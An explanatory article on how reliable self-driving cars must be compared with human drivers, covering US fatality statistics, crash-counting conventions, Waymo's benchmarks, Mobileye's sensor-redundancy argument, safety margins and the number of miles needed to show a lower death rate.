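# How Reliable Self-Driving Cars Must Be Compared with Human Drivers, and Whether People Will Accept Deaths Caused by Machines

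## How road deaths are counted and what a self-driving car is compared with

A self-driving car uses hardware and software to steer, brake and monitor the road in place of a person. Passengers in Phoenix, Arizona, have been able to ride in such cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020. The debate over them is about how reliable they must be to match or beat human drivers, and whether people will tolerate the deaths that still occur when a machine is driving.

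Human driving in the United States kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so this adds up to more than 30,000 deaths annually. The rate per mile is still very low. Someone who drove 13,000 miles a year would need about 7,000 years to cover the average distance between one death and the next.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

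Many cars on sale today can steer and brake themselves on the highway but still need a driver. Engineers classify such systems on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, explains the upper levels. Level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, assist a human driver, who must stay alert and ready to take over at all times. Level 3 systems can drive without constant supervision in specified conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and respond when the car asks; very few cars have them. A Level 4 system does all the driving without human supervision within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places for which its makers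 designed it. Today's driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere in any conditions, but none exists.

A death in a Level 2 car can be explained by the system missing something or by the driver failing to catch it. IIHS points out that supervising a machine is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, so the driver and system together can do worse than either would alone. Crash figures for driver assistance, good or bad, therefore cannot substitute for figures on automated driving systems.

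Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest American operator of driverless cars. It was running in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo then had roughly 4,000 cars, gave more than half a million paid rides a week, and reportedly planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. The fleet numbers come from the news site Semafor. Tesla began autonomous rides only in 2025 and was not close to that scale. Amazon's Zoox also has robotaxis, and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide have built driverless fleets in China.

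Waymo is the only American self-driving company whose crash rate outsiders can compute. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, about as far as all American drivers together travel in 45 minutes. About nine tenths of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

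"Rider-only" means that the car has no human driver, but it may have no passenger either. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that 47.9% of Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. This affects injury counts because an empty robotaxi has no one inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Part of any gap in injuries per mile will come from empty seats rather than good driving, although an empty car can still hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another car.

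### The human death rate

The official US count comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It includes anyone, inside or outside a vehicle, who dies within 30 days of a motor vehicle crash on a public road. The fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by the distance all vehicles travelled. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths over about 3.32 trillion miles, which is 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one death per 91 million miles.

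The newest estimate is lower again. About 16,750 people died from January to June 2026, a rate of 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The full-year rate will probably be somewhat higher, because the second half of the year usually has more deaths per mile. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

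These are projections, which NHTSA revises when the full crash files arrive, but the revisions tend to be small. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* gave 39,345 deaths for 2024, and the later count was 39,254. A change of definition changes the number much more. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, counts deaths up to a year after the crash and includes crashes off public roads, such as those in driveways and parking lots. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 deaths for the same half of 2026, a tenth more than NHTSA's figure, and Carrier Management (2026) gives the Council's rate as 1.12. Anyone who compares a robotaxi fleet's death rate with that of human drivers has to use the same definition for both.

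The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In the United States it rose from 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and has since fallen most of the way back. A self-driving fleet with a rate of 1.2 would have been safer than the average American driver in 2021 but less safe than the average in 2025.

Death rates vary more by place than over time. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, though rates in the smallest states fluctuate a good deal from year to year because they have only a few dozen deaths. Among the states where Waymo has driven most, the rate is 1.50 in Arizona, 1.21 in Texas, 1.11 in California and 1.02 in Georgia. Rates differ even more between countries. Great Britain has recorded about 0.5 in recent years, so a car exactly as safe as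 the average American driver would be about twice as deadly as the average British driver.

Behind these averages lie large differences between roads, drivers and cars:

- Rural roads in the US have about one and a half times the death rate per mile of urban ones. Interstate highways, with no cross traffic and almost no pedestrians, have the lowest rate of any class of road.
- Teenage drivers have close to three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over. The rate rises again in old age, partly because older people are likelier to die of a given injury.
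- About three in ten US road deaths happen in crashes with a driver over the legal alcohol limit.
- People in old cars die more often in comparable crashes than people in new ones, which have stronger bodies, more airbags and stability control.

A robotaxi is a new car driven mostly on city streets, while the national average also includes drunk people driving old pickups on country roads at night. Beating that average has some value, but any new car on the same streets would have part of the same advantage, whoever or whatever is driving.

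### Deaths, crashes and crashed vehicles

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash and two crashed vehicles in 200 miles of driving. The crash rate depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted, and on whose miles the count is divided by.

| Measure | Both cars together (200 miles) | One car alone (100 miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 100 miles | 0.5 | 1 |
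| Crashed vehicles per 100 miles | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths per 100 miles, if one person dies | 0.5 | 1 |

If one of the cars is a robotaxi, its operator reports one crash in 100 miles. A reader who compares this with the crash rate for the whole road, 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, will conclude that the robotaxi crashes twice as often as the average car, even though the two cars have identical records. Only the middle row gives the same answer in both columns. For that reason, Waymo's human benchmark, the human crash rate with which it compares its fleet, is a rate of crashed vehicles per mile. IIHS also uses crash involvements.

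The same mistake is easy to make when comparing a fleet's fatal crashes with the national death rate. NHTSA counts each death once in its rate of 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, however many vehicles were involved. A fleet's record normally includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, even if another driver ran into it from behind. If the average fatal crash involves *v* vehicles and kills *d* people, the rate of fatal-crash involvements per vehicle mile is *v*/*d* times the death rate. In the US *v* is larger than *d*, because two-vehicle crashes that kill one person are much more common than single-vehicle crashes that kill several. An average fleet would therefore have more than 1.10 fatal-crash involvements per 100 million miles, and comparing the two figures directly would make it look worse than human drivers.

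The comparison also needs a rule for which vehicles count as having crashed. Police do not list vehicles that made no contact, and they record a parked car as a fixed object. Waymo therefore leaves out of its comparison any crash in which its car made no contact or was in a valid parking space. The same rule applies to human-driven cars. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and causes two other cars to collide, it adds nothing to Waymo's count, just as a human-driven car that did the same would add nothing to the benchmark.

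### Severity, and the crashes nobody reports

American police grade crash injuries by letter. K means killed, and A means a serious injury, called "incapacitating" on older forms. B means a minor but visible injury, C means a possible injury, such as a complaint of pain with no visible sign, and O means no apparent injury. The grades are rough because the officer at the scene usually assigns them, rather than a doctor. Studies of driverless fleets often use "serious injury or worse" to mean a crash in which someone received a K or an A.

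The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page show how much rarer crashes become as severity increases. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and give extra weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. On those streets, human-driven vehicles are in an injury crash once every 265,000 miles, a crash that sets off an airbag once every 620,000 miles, and a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.8 million miles. At the national rate, a death occurs once every 91 million miles. Researchers who want an answer within a few years rely on injury and airbag crashes because there are enough of them to count.

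Injuries are an uncertain guide to deaths, though. San Francisco's injury benchmark, 6.71 per million miles, is more than three times Phoenix's 1.95, yet Arizona's death rate is a third higher than California's. Statewide rates may differ from city rates, but speed is probably a large part of the explanation, because crowded, slow streets produce more injuries and fewer deaths than wide, fast ones.

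Police files also miss many crashes. Drivers must generally report a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those, to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported. NHTSA's estimate for injury crashes, which Waymo uses, is 32%. If so, police files contain 68% of injury crashes, and dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate by 47%. Without that correction, the 3.77 above would be about 2.6. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city, so this benchmark has uncertainty that its confidence interval does not include.

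The correction for minor crashes is larger and less certain. Waymo puts the share of property-damage crashes that go unreported at 60% in one passage of its page and 69.7% in another, which would multiply the human rate by 2.5 and 3.3 respectively. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes and serious injuries. If some of these also go unreported, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison makes the robotaxi look worse relative to human drivers than it is.

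A 2021 NHTSA rule, the Standing General Order, required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contact until an amendment in 2025 raised the threshold. Scraping a car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Of the collisions Waymo reported under the order, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

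The IIHS researchers tried to make companies' crash reports comparable with police records of human drivers' crashes. They took the reports that Waymo, Cruise (a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi business), Zoox and others filed from 2021 to 2024, and removed duplicates and incidents in which the automation was off or no real crash had happened. That left 736 crashes on public roads. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in 22% of them, so comparing all 736 with police-reported human crashes would have overstated the companies' crashes more than fourfold. The sorting depends on judgement. For instance, the researchers classed crashes in which a person complained of pain but left the scene as "unlikely to be reported", and a stricter reader could count some of those as likely to be reported.

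### Yardsticks

Even with the counting settled, someone has to say which human the machine should match. Four answers come up again and again:

- **The average driver:** the crash rate of all human driving on comparable roads, including the drunk, the tired and the distracted.
- **The sober and attentive driver:** the rate that would remain without those people.
- **The careful and competent driver:** a standard of conduct, which asks what a good driver would have done in the situation at hand. Britain has written it into law.
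- **A large multiple of the average:** ten times safer, say, which at the 2025 rate would mean 0.11 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 900 million.

The death rate for the average driver can be considerably higher than the rate for the average sober driver. Suppose, for illustration, that drunk drivers cover 1% of all miles and that their crashes account for 30% of deaths. Sober drivers then have a rate of 1.10 × 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.78, compared with 1.10 for all drivers. A self-driving fleet with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober one, which matters to a sober person deciding whether to let the car drive.

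Regulators and engineers also use two broader tests. A *positive risk balance* requires that automated driving cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces, or at most the same amount. *Absence of unreasonable risk* requires that no hazard remain that society would judge unacceptable, whatever the overall average. A system can pass one test and fail the other. A fleet that kills 40 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 100 passes the first test. But if ten of those 40 used wheelchairs, which the fleet's sensors misread, and human drivers would have killed only one wheelchair user, most people would still call the fault unacceptable. Conversely, a fleet might have hundreds of small hazards, each tolerable by itself, that together kill 110 people over the same distance. It would pass the second test but fail the first.

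The two tests also require different evidence. Checking a risk balance requires crash statistics, which take a great many miles of driving to collect. To look for unreasonable risk, a company examines the hazards one at a time, and it can start before its cars carry anyone.

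## Arithmetic: from deaths per mile to reliability per situation

To work out how often a car may get a single situation wrong, engineers need to divide the deaths per mile by the number of chances per mile to make a fatal mistake. Police count the deaths, but there is no agreed way to count the chances. Depending on what counts as a chance, the human success rate ranges from about 90% to more than 99.99999999%.

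### Dividing by decisions

Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the simplest calculation. Vance starts from one death per 100 million miles and assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, or 10 billion decisions per death.

One failure in 10 billion is a success rate of 99.99999999%, or ten nines of reliability. Engineers count the nines in the success rate, so 99.9% is three nines, or one failure in a thousand. Vance's post gives 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many and would mean one failure in 100 billion.

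Vance wanted to explain why self-driving cars had lagged so far behind other uses of machine learning. Top programs for reading handwritten digits got about 99.9% right on a standard test, and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, had reached about 99.997% with a text generator. By Vance's estimate, human drivers fail about 300,000 times less often than that text generator. Vance called the numbers rough, but was confident that any method of calculation would show humans to be many orders of magnitude more reliable.

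The 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and other choices are just as reasonable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes software that makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds, which is 1,200 decisions per mile at 30 miles per hour. We could also count manoeuvres. The drivers studied in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) changed lanes once every 7.64 miles. Every row below describes the same American drivers, with the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

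| Unit | One death per | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, ten a second at 30 mph | 109 billion decisions | 99.9999999991% |
| Decision, 100 per mile | 9.1 billion decisions | 99.999999989% |
| Mile | 91 million miles | 99.9999989% |
| Lane change, one per 7.64 miles | 12 million lane changes | 99.999992% |
| Hour at 30 mph | 3 million hours | 99.99997% |
| Year of 13,000 miles | 7,000 years | 99.986% |

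The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time* divides crashes by miles instead of deaths by decisions, and arrives at one crash per 552,983 miles. The article says that a self-driving car must avoid crashes at least 99.9982% of the time to be safer, but a car that just met this standard would crash ten times as often as the headline figure implies for human drivers. Two writers have now made mistakes in counting nines, so it is safer to write these rates as "one in so many".

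The robotaxi company Cruise commissioned work that put the crash rate of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco much higher, at one crash per 15,414 miles, or one per 85,027 miles counting only impacts at 5 mph or more. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises choices in that work that raise the human rate. However, much of the gap between 15,414 and 552,983 miles probably comes from light contact that police never record.

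### Dividing by conflicts

Most decisions on the road carry no danger at all. A more useful unit is the conflict, a moment when two road users will collide, or a car will leave the road, unless someone acts in time. The death rate is then a product of three numbers:

deaths per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts mishandled × deaths per mishandled conflict

Suppose a driver meets one dangerous conflict every 1,000 miles, and one mishandled conflict in 1,000 kills someone. In 100 million miles, the driver would meet 100,000 conflicts. At the average human rate, there would be 1.1 deaths over that distance, which means 1,100 mishandled conflicts, or 1.1% of the total. A driver who handles 98.9% of conflicts correctly is thus as safe as the average American. That is fewer than two nines of reliability, whereas Vance's calculation gives the same driver ten.

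The job is still difficult because the 98.9% applies only to hard situations, and a car that drove carelessly would encounter more of them.

Both assumptions were round numbers, but researchers have measured something close to them by putting cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) reports on 241 drivers who covered about 2 million miles. They had 82 crashes, but the researchers counted any physical contact, even with a kerb, so police recorded only 15 of them. The drivers also had 761 near-crashes, which needed a rapid and severe evasive manoeuvre, and 8,295 milder incidents.

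Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, used data from a larger American project of the same kind. They counted only near-crashes that were the driver's own fault and left out minor ones with kerbs, cones and small animals. The table gives conflict rates from both studies, with crashes and near-crashes added together.

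| Drivers and events | One conflict per | Conflicts that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study, crashes and near-crashes | 2,400 miles | 9.7% |
| 100-Car study, milder incidents included | 220 miles | 0.9% |
| SHRP2, ages 16–19 | 4,800 miles | 11% |
| SHRP2, ages 20–24 | 5,700 miles | 10% |
| SHRP2, ages 35–54 | 9,300 miles | 3.6% |
| SHRP2, ages 70 and over | 10,400 miles | 24% |

The 98.9% in the worked example falls within the 100-Car study's range of 90.3% to 99.1%. That range is wide because the result depends heavily on how alarming an event must be to count. The result also depends on how the events are found. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* reports that algorithms searched 5.5 million recorded trips in the larger project, with people checking the results, and found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. In that collection, 36% of conflicts ended in a crash.

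The third number in the product follows from the other two. The 100-Car drivers made contact with something about once every 24,000 miles. If deaths in their crashes occurred at the 2025 national rate, about one contact in 3,700 was fatal. The worked example assumed one in 1,000, which would suit a stricter definition of "mishandled" that excludes scraped kerbs.

In the table, drivers over 70 got into the fewest conflicts per mile, yet they crashed about as often as teenagers because they escaped a much smaller share of them. Drivers aged 35 to 54 had slightly more conflicts than the over-70s but about a sixth as many crashes. Avoiding conflicts and escaping them are separate skills, so a self-driving car could be worse than people at one and still be safer overall. It could also become ten times safer without a tenfold improvement in any single factor. For example, if it had half as many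 conflicts per mile, mishandled half the share of them, and caused 40% of the deaths per mishandled conflict, its deaths per mile would be a tenth of the human rate.

Drivers also differ a great deal within any age group. In the 100-Car study, NHTSA found that 7% of drivers had no crash, near-crash or incident, while the worst 7% had at least three crashes or minor collisions.

### Why the simple division misleads

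Several readers of Vance's essay objected to treating a drive as a string of decisions that could each kill. One replied that a driver makes far more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most of the bad ones with the next. The American Automobile Association's *A report of driving errors made by 10,860 licensed drivers* (1965) supports this. It counted 143,695 errors, about one every 0.4 mile. At the 2025 death rate, that would mean one death per 230 million errors. American roads were several times deadlier per mile in 1965, but even then only one error in tens of millions was fatal.

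The same goes for software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car's cameras miss a slower vehicle 100 metres ahead but detect it a tenth of a second later, nobody on board will notice. The ten nines describe how rarely a driver's decision ends in death, and drivers also make wrong decisions that kill nobody. Software can therefore match human drivers without achieving ten nines on every camera frame.

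Other people also save drivers from their mistakes, as when a pedestrian steps back or the car behind brakes in time. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and vehicles so that human errors in particular are less likely to end in a crash. One reader said that people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because they could too easily jerk the joystick to one side. Some of the nines in human drivers' reliability therefore come from the design of the wheel and the road. A self-driving car uses the same roads, but it may make mistakes that engineers didn't design those roads to handle.

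Another reply questioned the comparison with image recognition. A person who sees something baffling ahead can slow down without having to classify it correctly. A program that could similarly decline to answer when unsure would score much better on the digits it did answer. Another reader doubted that software could yet detect its own uncertainty on harder tasks, which a car would need to do in order to slow down when it should.

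Readers also argued about whether to count drunk drivers in the human average. One answered that the average would be the right comparison if self-driving cars replaced all drivers at once, since drunk drivers would be replaced too. But the cars arrive a few at a time, and a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober. Cheaper taxis might also attract some people who would otherwise have driven drunk.

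Averages hide a more serious problem when failures cluster in one kind of situation. A car might handle everything perfectly except one odd situation, such as an overturned lorry across the lanes. If it meets this situation once every 100,000 miles, fails every time, and kills someone in one of every 1,000 failures, it kills one person per 100 million miles, almost as many as the average human driver. Yet it handles 99% of the conflicts in the worked example without fault. A 10,000-mile test drive would most likely not include the situation it fails in.

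Human drivers' mistakes also vary more than those of a robotaxi fleet. When one person misreads a new kind of road barrier, the next driver will usually read it correctly. The cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so if one misreads the barrier, they can all misread it on the same day. The division assumes that the past failure rate will continue, which is roughly true for 240 million separate drivers but much less certain for thousands of cars running the same software. However, a company that finds the fault can correct it in every car at once, which is impossible with human drivers.

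### Mobileye's target: one death per billion hours

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and chips for driver assistance. They estimated the chance of a fatal accident in one hour of human driving at one in a million (10⁻⁶). They proposed that self-driving cars should be a thousand times safer, with a chance of one in a billion (10⁻⁹).

They reasoned that society was unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines. They called a thousandfold reduction a "reasonable" assumption but offered no survey or experiment to support it. The number was inspired by deaths caused by airbags and by aviation, where, they wrote, 10⁻⁹ is the probability that a wing will spontaneously come off in mid-air. Both comparisons concern machinery that hurts people who have done nothing wrong. The public may see a robotaxi crash the same way, but a wing's function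 is much simpler than driving.

Deaths per mile equal deaths per hour divided by speed in miles per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues assumed 30 miles per hour, so their rate of one death per million hours of human driving becomes one per 30 million miles, or 3.3 per 100 million. That is three times the actual American rate of 1.10. Their hourly rate would be right only if Americans averaged 91 miles per hour. At 30 miles per hour, the correct rate is one death in about 3 million hours.

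The target of one death per billion hours comes to one per 30 billion miles. A car that met it would be about 330 times safer than the average American driver in 2025, rather than 1,000 times. If all American driving met the target, about 110 people a year would die on the roads, compared with 36,640 in 2025.

Fleet size is another argument for aiming high. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, starts from one injury accident per 50,000 hours of human driving. Self-driving cars that had one accident per million hours would be 20 times better, but a million of them on the road at once would have an accident every hour, which Weast thought society might not accept. A million human drivers would have 20 accidents in the same hour, so the argument works only if people react to the number of self-driving crashes in the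 news and ignore the crashes avoided.

On a page about its safety methodology, Mobileye has since proposed that regulators start with a much milder rule, requiring roughly the same average time between failures as human drivers have, although its own goal for perception is as long a time as possible. Amnon Shashua, the Mobileye chief executive who co-wrote the 2017 target, has also called cars ten times better than people a "huge achievement" from society's point of view, according to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*. The company still argued that cameras alone were not enough.

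### Multiplying reliability with independent sensors

Testing a car for a billion hours is hard, so Mobileye split the problem into planning and sensing. Planning is what the car does once it knows what is around it. Mobileye's 2017 paper sets out formal rules on safe distances and right of way, and proves that a car that follows them never causes an accident if its hardware works and its information about its surroundings is correct. The car could still cause an accident through hardware faults, software bugs or mistakes in sensing. For sensing, Mobileye proposed several subsystems that use different technologies and fail independently.

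If two subsystems each miss a danger with probability *p* in a given hour, and their failures are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². Two such subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail together once in 100 million hours.

Two subsystems leave an awkward choice, however. If the car brakes whenever either one reports danger, it rarely misses anything, but it brakes for the false alarms of both. Those can kill as well when the car is going fast and someone is close behind. If it brakes only when both agree, it has the opposite problem. The 2017 design therefore uses three subsystems and a majority vote, so that a mistake of either kind needs two of them to be wrong together. There are three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake, which gives an upper limit of

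6 × *c* × *p*²

Here *c* measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. If they are independent, *c* is 1. With *p* at one in 100,000 hours, the limit is then 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, just inside the target of 10⁻⁹. The paper concludes that each subsystem could be tested separately on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* similarly claims that the company's later design, which has one camera channel and one radar and lidar channel (lidar measures distance with laser light), would need tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that blends all its sensors first.

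How often both subsystems fail together depends mainly on *c*, the share of failures whose cause disables both. If *c* is 1 in 100, they fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often, even if their other failures almost never coincide. To meet the target, *c* can be no more than about 1 in 10,000.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues gave physical reasons to expect a small *c*. Radar works in bad weather, when cameras have trouble, and cameras are unaffected by the metal objects that can cause radar errors. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects, whereas lidar may detect objects that aren't there when its light reflects off particles in the air. A car would also slow down if it detected that its sensors were working poorly.

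These are good reasons to believe that the sensors differ, but the subsystems may still share other causes of failure. They may rely on the same map, power supply or computer. Their developers may have trained them on examples labelled by the same people, who never labelled an overturned lorry. An object can also be so strange that every method of detection fails, whatever physics each method relies on.

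Testing the subsystems one at a time also doesn't reveal how often they fail together. To show that no more than one camera failure in 10,000 coincides with a radar failure, engineers would need to observe about 10,000 camera failures. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes a billion hours, the amount of testing the design was supposed to avoid. Engineers can shorten the testing by provoking failures with fog machines or mud on the lens, but only for the causes they have thought of. The claimed reliability therefore depends mostly on an engineering argument that the subsystems fail independently, and only partly on measurements.

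The multiplication also leaves out how long failures last. Weast multiplies 10,000 hours by 10,000 hours to get 100 million hours, but the actual interval between joint failures depends on that duration. If each failure lasts one second, two independent subsystems that each fail every 10,000 hours will be down together about once in 180 billion hours. If each lasts ten hours, because the mud isn't wiped off, they will be down together about once in 5 million hours. The paper also contains two plainer errors. It converts 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour into 30 billion miles, when the product is 300 million. It also describes a system that fails every 100 million hours as 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although its own human figure of 50,000 hours makes the ratio 2,000.

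### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and he said each further nine takes as much work as the one before. He estimated that the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

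This explains why early demonstrations misled many people. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014 and thought that the technology was very close. But a car that fails once in every hundred trips will give most riders a perfect ride and still be nowhere near ready for the public.

The rule can't be used for a forecast because Karpathy did not say what his nines were a percentage of. At two or three nines every five years, a car that starts at 90% would need 15 to 22 years to reach the ten nines in Vance's essay, but only about two years to reach the 98.9% per conflict in the worked example.

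Comparisons between two drivers depend little on the choice of unit, because a driver who fails a tenth as often has about one more nine in any unit. So a car ten times safer than people has one more nine than they do, and a car a thousand times safer has three more. If Karpathy is right, going from matching people to being ten times safer takes about as much work as any earlier step.

Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb, and he offered no measurements for it. The work might grow with each nine because failures become harder to find. After each nine, engineers must drive ten times as far to collect 100 examples of the car's mistakes. A growing fleet can supply those miles without much extra effort per mile, which may be why the work has felt constant to someone in charge of it.

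Karpathy also said that self-driving was "not even near done". He argued that few driverless cars were on the road and that remote staff were probably helping them more than passengers realised. He admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system, and Waymo's fleet now has about 4,000 cars. But if remote staff help with the hardest situations, a fleet's crash record measures the combined reliability of the cars and the staff. A fleet that expanded without more remote staff could therefore become less reliable.

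### Margins of ten and a hundred

Some safety engineers want self-driving cars to be about ten times safer than human drivers when operating in large numbers, with a design that aims for a hundred times safer. The margin allows for what the engineers do not know. Bridge builders also make a structure stronger than the expected load requires for this reason, but their margin is much smaller, often a factor of two.

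| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death | Deaths a year if all US driving met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human driver, 2025 | 1.10 | 91 million | 36,640 |
| Ten times safer | 0.11 | 910 million | 3,660 |
| A hundred times safer | 0.011 | 9.1 billion | 370 |
| Mobileye's 10⁻⁹ per hour, at 30 mph | 0.0033 | 30 billion | 110 |

The first argument for a tenfold safety margin is that human drivers' safety varies widely. A car only slightly safer than the national average may be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces in a particular city, and a tenfold margin would cover most such differences. It would also allow for passengers who overrate their own driving and want a car better than the driver they think they are. Finally, it would protect the company, because newspapers report robotaxi crashes that they would ignore if a person had been driving, and a defect that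 a court finds in one car is likely to be present in the whole fleet.

The second factor of ten allows for mistakes in prediction. Before launch, a company can only estimate how safe its cars will be, using simulations, test drives and engineering arguments like Mobileye's about its sensors, and engineers tend to be optimistic. If a team expects its car to be a hundred times safer than human drivers and is wrong by a factor of ten, the car is still ten times safer. The same error in a car expected only to match human drivers would mean ten times as many deaths as they cause.

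Such a margin is harder to build into software than into a bridge, where twice as much steel carries about twice the load. Doubling the code mostly doubles the number of bugs, so a team has to get its extra safety from other things, such as independent sensors, slower driving or limits on where and in what conditions the car operates.

The case for having a margin is stronger than the case for any particular number. The argument doesn't show why the number should be ten instead of five or twenty, though ten is conveniently round. Requiring a company to achieve the margin before its cars may drive at all could also lead to more deaths. Over 10 billion miles, average human drivers kill 110 people, while a fleet three times safer would kill about 37. Keeping that fleet off the road until it was ten times safer would therefore result in about 73 more deaths for every 10 billion miles that people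 drove in its place.

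## Statistical theory: how many miles show a lower death rate

A regulator who wants to admit only fleets that are safer than human drivers can learn little from counting deaths over a short record, because deaths are so rare. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver has about a one in three chance of covering its first 100 million miles without killing anyone.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show a lower death rate than human drivers. They used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 2025 rate is almost the same, so using it would barely change their answers.

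### A record without deaths

Let *R* be the chance of driving one mile without a death. At the human rate, *R* is 99.9999989%. If every mile carries the same risk, independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *R*ⁿ. The confidence that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe as human drivers is then

*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ

For 95% confidence, *R*ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, so

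*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet just as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving this many miles without a death. This is different from a 95% chance that the fleet is safer, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the fleet drove any miles.

The required distance depends on the confidence level wanted. For 99% confidence it is 422 million miles, and for 50%, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, it is 64 million. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles are close to the 95% figure, but the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

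The formula also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes would be more accurate and would somewhat reduce the number of miles needed, because an average fleet's rate of involvement in fatal crashes is higher than the death rate.

### Allowing for some deaths

A real fleet will eventually kill someone, and the calculation must then allow for chance in the number of deaths. If we expect *x* deaths, the actual number will typically differ from *x* by about √*x*. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√*x* on either side of the count, or 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, that share must be 0.2, so *x* must be about 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths.

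Suppose instead that the fleet's true rate is 20% lower than the human one, or 0.872 per 100 million miles, and its operator wants to show that it is lower. The gap between the fleet's deaths and the deaths human drivers would have caused grows in proportion to the distance, while the random scatter grows only with its square root. RAND's test requires the gap to be 1.645 times the scatter, which corresponds to 95% confidence when only an improvement counts. With λ₀ for the human rate and λ₁ for the fleet's, this gives

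*n* = λ₁ × (1.645 / (λ₀ − λ₁))² ≈ 4.97 billion miles

Over that distance we would expect the fleet to kill 43 people and human drivers to kill 54. But bad luck could easily push the fleet's count to 46, and the test would fail to show the improvement. A study of this length has a statistical power of 50%, so it would miss the improvement half the time. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11.3 billion miles.

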